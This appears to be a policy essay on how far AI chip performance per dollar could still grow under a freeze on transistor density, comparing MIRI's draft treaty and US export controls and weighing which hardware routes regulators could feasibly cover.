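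Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that moving data between memory and processor physically limits AI progress, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). The low total reflects this limit, with arithmetic and memory each gaining only 1.5-fold.

Gains from specialised design may also run out. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) reaches that conclusion by revising Amdahl's law, the basis of the earlier speedup formula. Programmable hardware becomes more valuable as researchers improve their models and software, while a circuit built for one narrow function does not. Past a certain threshold, devoting more of a chip to such circuits is no longer worthwhile. Fuchs and Wentzlaff add that design gains fade as a field settles on its methods, and nearly all large AI models now share one basic design, the transformer.

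In the low case, owners would have little reason to replace their chips. Keeping them for ten years instead of five would raise the total gain in performance per dollar from 1.4 times to about 2.5 times, or to about 2 times if the buyer pays 10% interest.

### The case for a high total

Over the past decade, design improvements sped up Nvidia's chips far more than process improvements did, though much of the design gain came from using shorter number formats. Dan Fu of Together AI, which sells AI computing, argues that developers still leave much of their chips' capacity unused. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his view that designing software and hardware together will bring the next tenfold gain. The company profits from that kind of work, but the low utilisation figures given earlier support his claim about unused capacity.

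Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia's research arm, argues that human designers miss large gains because they test so few ideas. He estimates that a well-funded company considers 50 to 100 fundamentally different designs per generation. His best example is that a single type of chip can't suit both reading prompts and writing answers. Using different hardware for each could raise throughput 1.8 to 2.5-fold, yet the industry sold uniform chips for years. This change alone would supply all of the 1.8-fold design gain in the middle case, but it is another gain that can happen only once.

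He proposes using language models to invent and screen thousands of designs a week. To test the idea, he took 95 recent papers on chip architecture, had one model extract the problem from each paper's opening pages, and another propose solutions without seeing the paper's answer. The system matched the published solution in 232 of 475 attempts and found a different workable one in 239.

The test is weaker than those numbers suggest. A third language model judged the answers, and some of the papers may have been in the training data as preprints. The article also reports a different version of the result, with 165 attempts and 32% exact matches. A workable mechanism also might not make a chip much faster. Even a perfect search wouldn't shorten the 18 months it takes to turn a finished design into a working chip, or get around the physical limits.

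Sankaralingam sees AI's settling on transformers as an advantage, because a stable target is easier to optimise for. Fuchs and Wentzlaff treat the same stability as the reason that gains fade. Both can be right for a time, since designers would find the remaining gains sooner and also run out of them sooner.

In a freeze, companies might also move much of the research money they now spend on shrinking transistors into packaging, memory and design. That spending would improve chips quickly. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that factories can often start printing a new chip design without delay, while better lithography machines have to be built and installed first.

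The essay also estimates that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of performance per dollar. Suppose the redirected money raised total research on the open routes by 50% over the decade. At the historical rate, performance per dollar would end up 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times as high as without the extra money. If each doubling of research produced one doubling of performance per dollar, it would end up 1.5 times as high.

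The lower figure, a 1.5-fold boost, is more plausible for a freeze. The historical record includes gains from smaller transistors, which the freeze would rule out, and from one-time changes that designers have already made. A 7.6-fold boost would raise the middle total from 9.6 to about 73, more than the high case, even though the routes have physical limits. Forethought expects the return to fall as chips approach their limits, though probably not below one doubling. Many process engineers also have skills that would help with bonding dies or building memory but not with designing processors. A 1.5-fold boost would raise the middle total to about 14.

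### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case alone.

| Assumption | Pessimistic value | Total | Optimistic value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the length of numbers halves | 0 | 5.8 | 2 | 14 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 5.4 | 40% | 13 |
| Memory bandwidth at the same cost | 1.5-fold | 7.0 | 6-fold | 12 |
| Time waiting for other chips | unchanged | 7.2 | quartered | 12 |
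| Other design changes | none | 7.8 | 3.1-fold | 11 |

Shorter numbers and Nvidia's margin move the total most, each by a factor of about 2.5. Researchers can already test how well models work with 2-bit numbers. The margin depends on competition, which a freeze could either strengthen or weaken.

The return on research could matter more than either, since five doublings instead of one would make the result five times as large. But Nvidia pays for its research out of its profits, so the high case, which combines thin margins with rapid design progress, would need somebody else to fund the work.

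The speedup depends little on the choice of program because memory and arithmetic improve by similar amounts. If the chip spent 75% of its time waiting for memory and only 10% on arithmetic, it would be 4.6 times as fast in the middle case instead of 4.5. The choice would matter much more if either memory or arithmetic stopped improving.

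## Which of these routes would a freeze also have to cover?

A node freeze would still allow progress on the other routes, which in the middle case above raises work per dollar 9.6-fold in ten years. The table repeats that calculation with more of the routes held at today's level.

| What the freeze covers | Gain in work per dollar after ten years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density only | 9.6 | 25% |
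| Density and memory bandwidth | 5.5 | 19% |
| Density and chip design, including shorter numbers | 4.5 | 16% |
| Density, memory and design | 2.7 | 10% |
| Density, memory, design, packaging and optical links | 2.1 | 8% |
| All of these, with production costs and margins also unchanged | 1.1 | 1% |

Freezing memory improvements removes a little under half of the gain, and freezing chip design improvements removes a little over half. Even with every technical route closed, work per dollar still doubles, almost entirely because prices fall. To keep AI computing scarce, a freeze would need to cover memory and chip design, and also either prices or the number of chips.

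### What the treaty drafts cover

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors.

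The draft sets no cap on transistor density, but it covers most of the other routes. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication of its logic and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly. Advanced-packaging tools count as AI chip manufacturing equipment, so the United States and China would both have to approve every sale, even between member countries. The draft also restricts research on making AI chips and their components, and on designing faster or more efficient ones.

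Optical links fall partly outside these rules. The draft lists networking equipment as AI hardware, but its controls on production and research concern chips and their components. Inspectors could still limit the bandwidth between chips in a data centre. The draft restricts research but does not expressly stop companies from selling the products of earlier research. TSMC has already announced packages for 2028 and 2029, so a treaty signed now might allow several years of planned improvements.

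The agreement has no separate rule on prices, but its governing council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same hardware rules but no limit on output. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, keeps the threshold of 16 H100s and the restrictions on chip research.

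One blunter proposal from advocates of a halt would end all production of AI chips for data centres, using controls on EUV machines and on contracts with foundries. Another would close the factories and get rid of the chips already in use. Either would cover memory, packaging and design, because a better design is useless if nobody may build it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the same book website, argues that stopping production would require monitoring only a few key suppliers, and that rebuilding the supply chain elsewhere would probably take more than a decade.

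A freeze that controlled only EUV machines would not be enough, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips without them. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, but under such a freeze Huawei would become the world's largest maker of AI chips.

### Chips that fall outside the definition

MIRI's draft defines AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", meaning chips made on a 28 nm or more advanced process. Under that definition, a chip made on a coarser process cannot be an AI chip, however fast it is. This excludes Peking University's analogue equation solver, which uses a 40 nm process, and the stacked chip that SkyWater made for Stanford and its partners, which uses a 90/130 nm process. Makers can also print optical circuits on old equipment. But IBM and Micron's analogue flash array would count as an advanced computer chip because it includes a 14 nm logic die.

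A digital chip could also escape the freeze. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, an 8-bit multiplier takes up 282 square micrometres. If a designer filled a tenth of an 800 mm² die with these multipliers and ran them at 500 MHz, the chip would do about 280 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a seventh of the H100's rate. This rough estimate leaves out the adders and power use. Such a chip would also need fast memory, and under the draft, inspectors would monitor the factories that make that memory.

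Another clause narrows the gap by applying the limit of 16 H100s to any networked cluster with that much computing power. Scher and colleagues say they chose this limit because no sharp line separates AI chips from others. Inspectors could therefore act against a large cluster of 45 nm or optical chips once they found it. But the rules on selling AI chips and researching better designs depend on the narrower definition.

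The gap matters little today, because Lightmatter's optical processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and it would take about 240 of them to match 16 H100s. But a treaty meant to last for decades would do better to define AI chips by what they can compute.

Recognising an AI chip by its parts also has limits. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to identify today's chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplying circuits. Chips from Cerebras, Taalas and Groq keep the model on the chip instead of in high-bandwidth memory. Groq used an old 14 nm process, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from the campaign group PauseAI. Inspectors would have to examine the circuits of such chips, not just look for memory stacks beside them.

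### How to measure a stacked chip

The effect of a density cap also depends on how regulators count layers. A freeze might, for example, have limited SMIC to 114 million transistors per square millimetre, the density of Huawei's flat Kirin 9030 Pro. The folded Kirin 9050 Pro could then have passed or failed, depending on whether the rule counted each layer separately or added them together.

| How the cap is written | Result for the folded chip | Allowed? | Weakness of the wording |
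|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the process | N+3 and, reportedly, N+2 | Yes | A company can rename a denser process |
| Transistors per mm² in each layer | about 114 in the denser layer | Yes | A maker can stack any number of layers |
| All transistors divided by all the silicon | 88 | Yes | A coarse layer can hide a very dense one |
| All transistors divided by the area covered | 175 | No | It also bans stacking that makes nothing cheaper |

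A maker could easily exploit an average over all the silicon by bonding a die with 160 million transistors per square millimetre to an equally large one with 60 million, because the average of 110 million would pass. Counting by the area covered would be too strict, because it would ban the folded chip even though its extra density came from using more silicon.

If a freeze aims to stop transistors from getting cheaper, capping the density of each layer works best when the layers are separate dies, because each extra die takes up more wafer area. Transistor layers built on top of one another on the same wafer would need a separate rule.

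### What the US export rules show

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has been trying since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips from China. Its rules target particular countries and don't aim at worldwide scarcity, but they show how chipmakers respond to technical limits. They rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits per number.

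The H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,840. Using shorter numbers doesn't raise TPP, so a TPP limit wouldn't restrict the gains from them.

The 2022 rule restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese buyers the A800 and later the H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then dropped the link-speed test and restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

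That amendment also introduced performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. The strictest tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 therefore needs more than 810 mm² of silicon to stay out of that tier. The H100 has about the same area and more than three times the TPP. Only dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area, so adding cheap dies with older transistors doesn't lower the density. Stacking a second identical die doubles both TPP and area, so the density doesn't change.

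Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is about 2,370, roughly 15% of the H100's, but its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. By the earlier formula, it could generate up to 57 tokens a second for one user of a 70 GB model, compared with 48 for the H100. In April 2025, about 18 months after the 2023 rule, the US government began requiring licences for the H20 because of its memory and link bandwidth.

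Chinese firms had meanwhile been buying memory stacks for their own chips. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to Squire Patton Boggs' legal analysis, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, these controls and a refined definition of an advanced process seem meant to close potential loopholes. For ordinary memory dies, regulators replaced a limit in nanometres with measurable quantities, including bits per square millimetre and the number of vertical connections through each die.

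After TSMC's dies had reached Huawei through Sophgo, the Bureau of Industry and Security then extended its controls to packaging. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or finer process is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so is to have a trusted packager confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The count covers every die in the package, so using chiplets or stacking dies doesn't avoid the limit.

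The United States has also loosened the rules for reasons unrelated to engineering. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain exports to China with case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. The revision caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and forbids sellers to divert foundry capacity from American customers.

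The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under arms embargoes. Linked data centres count as one. The limit equals about 760 H100s, or 300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and does not count memory stacks sold separately.

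The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to a list that already had about 40 countries, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted. They need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers based in some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as "authorized".

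The export limit is about 47 times the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities. At 40% of peak speed, a company renting 760 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft would allow for a training run, in about 39 days. A limit written to preserve one country's lead can therefore be far too loose for a treaty meant to stop everyone.

### Which routes a few factories control

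| Route | Middle gain alone | Who makes it | Can inspectors find it? | Harm to ordinary electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 1.7 | Chip designers and AI researchers | Only once it appears in a chip or model | Small |
| Faster stacked memory | 1.5 | Three companies | Yes, though the plants also make ordinary memory | Small |
| Other chip design | 1.2 | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and many start-ups | At the foundry | Small if the rule covers only AI chips |
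| Packaging and stacking | 1.2 | TSMC and a few others, including ASE | Mostly | Moderate |
| Optical links | 1.1 | Many makers of lasers, modules and photonic chips | Poorly | Large, because telecom networks use similar parts |
| In-memory and analogue computing | 1.0 | Laboratories and older factories | Poorly | Small so far |
| Lower prices | 2.1 | Every seller | Regulators can count output | Small |

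Stacked memory is the easiest route to add to a freeze. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and almost all of it goes into AI chips. A freeze on stacked memory would do less harm to ordinary electronics than a node freeze, because phones and laptops use much of the most advanced logic. Limiting stacked memory might even help phone and laptop buyers by freeing wafers for ordinary memory.

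The rule would have to limit memory bandwidth as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Otherwise designers could get around it by attaching more ordinary memory, keeping more of the model on the chip, or stacking flash. MIRI's draft already lets inspectors limit the memory bandwidth that chips in a data centre use.

A freeze would have to treat packaging more carefully. Few plants do hybrid bonding, and regulators could set a minimum distance between copper pads much as they would cap transistor density. The finest pads in use are Huawei's, 1.5 micrometres apart, so a worldwide minimum at that level would still let TSMC go from 6 micrometres to 1.5, which allows 16 times as many connections in the same area. Banning the technique outright would hurt buyers who have nothing to do with data centres, because AMD uses stacked dies in ordinary processors and Huawei uses them in phones.

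Engineers can send a chip design across a border in seconds. Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at ten of the most important chip companies, though they think there may be only a few thousand crucial researchers. They suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals. A regulator could also check designs when they reach a foundry, since designers of fast AI chips depend on only a handful of foundries. US rules already require foundries to check who designed a chip, and a licence for each new AI chip design would extend that check to what the chip does.

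Such a licence could easily exempt phones. The AI processor in Huawei's newest phone chip does 70 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 560, 1/28 of the H100's. Specialised chips are harder to rate. Taalas's HC1 generates 17,000 tokens a second from a model with 8 billion weights, which takes about 270 trillion operations a second. If those are counted as 8-bit operations, the HC1 has a TPP of about 2,200, a seventh of the H100's, but it serves one user 40 times as fast as the H100's memory would allow with 8-bit weights.

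Shorter number formats are even harder to stop, because much of the work is teaching models to tolerate rounding errors, which researchers can do in software. Optical links have too many suppliers and too many other uses to be worth covering for a gain of about 10%, especially since inspectors could limit the links inside data centres.

### Freeze less, freeze more or count the chips

The case for a node freeze alone is that it would be simple to police and would still slow hardware down. In the middle case, peak performance per dollar, as Epoch AI measures it, grows 21% a year, well below the recent 49%. But better algorithms reduce training costs faster than hardware does at either rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given ability fall threefold each year. Combined with 49% a year from hardware, that would cut the cost of a given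 ability a thousandfold in 4.6 years. With 21% it would take 5.4 years, so the node freeze would delay the thousandfold drop by about nine months. Stopping all hardware progress would delay it by 20 months.

Supporters can reply that algorithmic progress also depends on hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If scarcer computing slowed that progress to a doubling each year, the thousandfold fall would take 7.8 years with hardware improving 21% a year. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. Companies could also still buy more of the permitted chips under a node freeze.

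MIRI's draft takes the wider approach, limiting memory, packaging and research as well as training. Critics can object that a research ban would cover hundreds of thousands of people and be hard to verify, particularly in countries outside the treaty. MIRI concedes that hardware research in those countries could reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous work. It proposes denying them chips and manufacturing equipment, so that they have few machines to improve and their existing chips wear out. This plan depends heavily on China joining, since SMIC and Huawei already have a partial supply chain of their own.

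The ban can work without being perfect, because a company would have to go through a factory to sell a secret improvement in large numbers. It would be weakest for algorithms and shorter number formats, which people can develop without a factory.

Limiting how much TPP a company may own, instead of freezing chip technology, covers every route at once, including lower prices, because cheaper chips don't let the company own more TPP. The cap would still loosen a little, because faster memory, better links and shorter number formats let the same TPP do more useful work. Over ten years, work per unit of TPP would grow about 1.7-fold in the middle case and about 2.8-fold in the high case, compared with 9.6-fold and 43-fold for work per dollar.

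The weak point of a cap on chips is enforcement. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Cheaper hardware would make enforcement harder. They set the limit at 16 H100s partly because few individuals can afford that many, but in the middle case, peak performance per dollar rises 6.6-fold in ten years, which would cut the price of the same amount of computing from $500,000 to about $76,000. A cap would therefore work better combined with some limit on hardware progress.

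If a freeze also limited how people use chips, inspectors could prevent training but still allow finished models to run by fitting slow cables between chips, because training needs much faster links, at least with the methods of 2025. If running an existing model became dangerous in itself, slow cables would not help, and inspectors would have to check what the chips were computing.

Ending production or dismantling the factories would remove part of this burden, because inspectors would have fewer chips to monitor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that either step would also lengthen the warning time. A country that broke the treaty could use existing chips at once, but a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build them. They still prefer to let monitored production continue, because chips have valuable uses in medicine, science and ordinary business, and because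 they think tracking is feasible. If it isn't, their draft treaty requires factories that inspectors cannot monitor to stop making AI chips.
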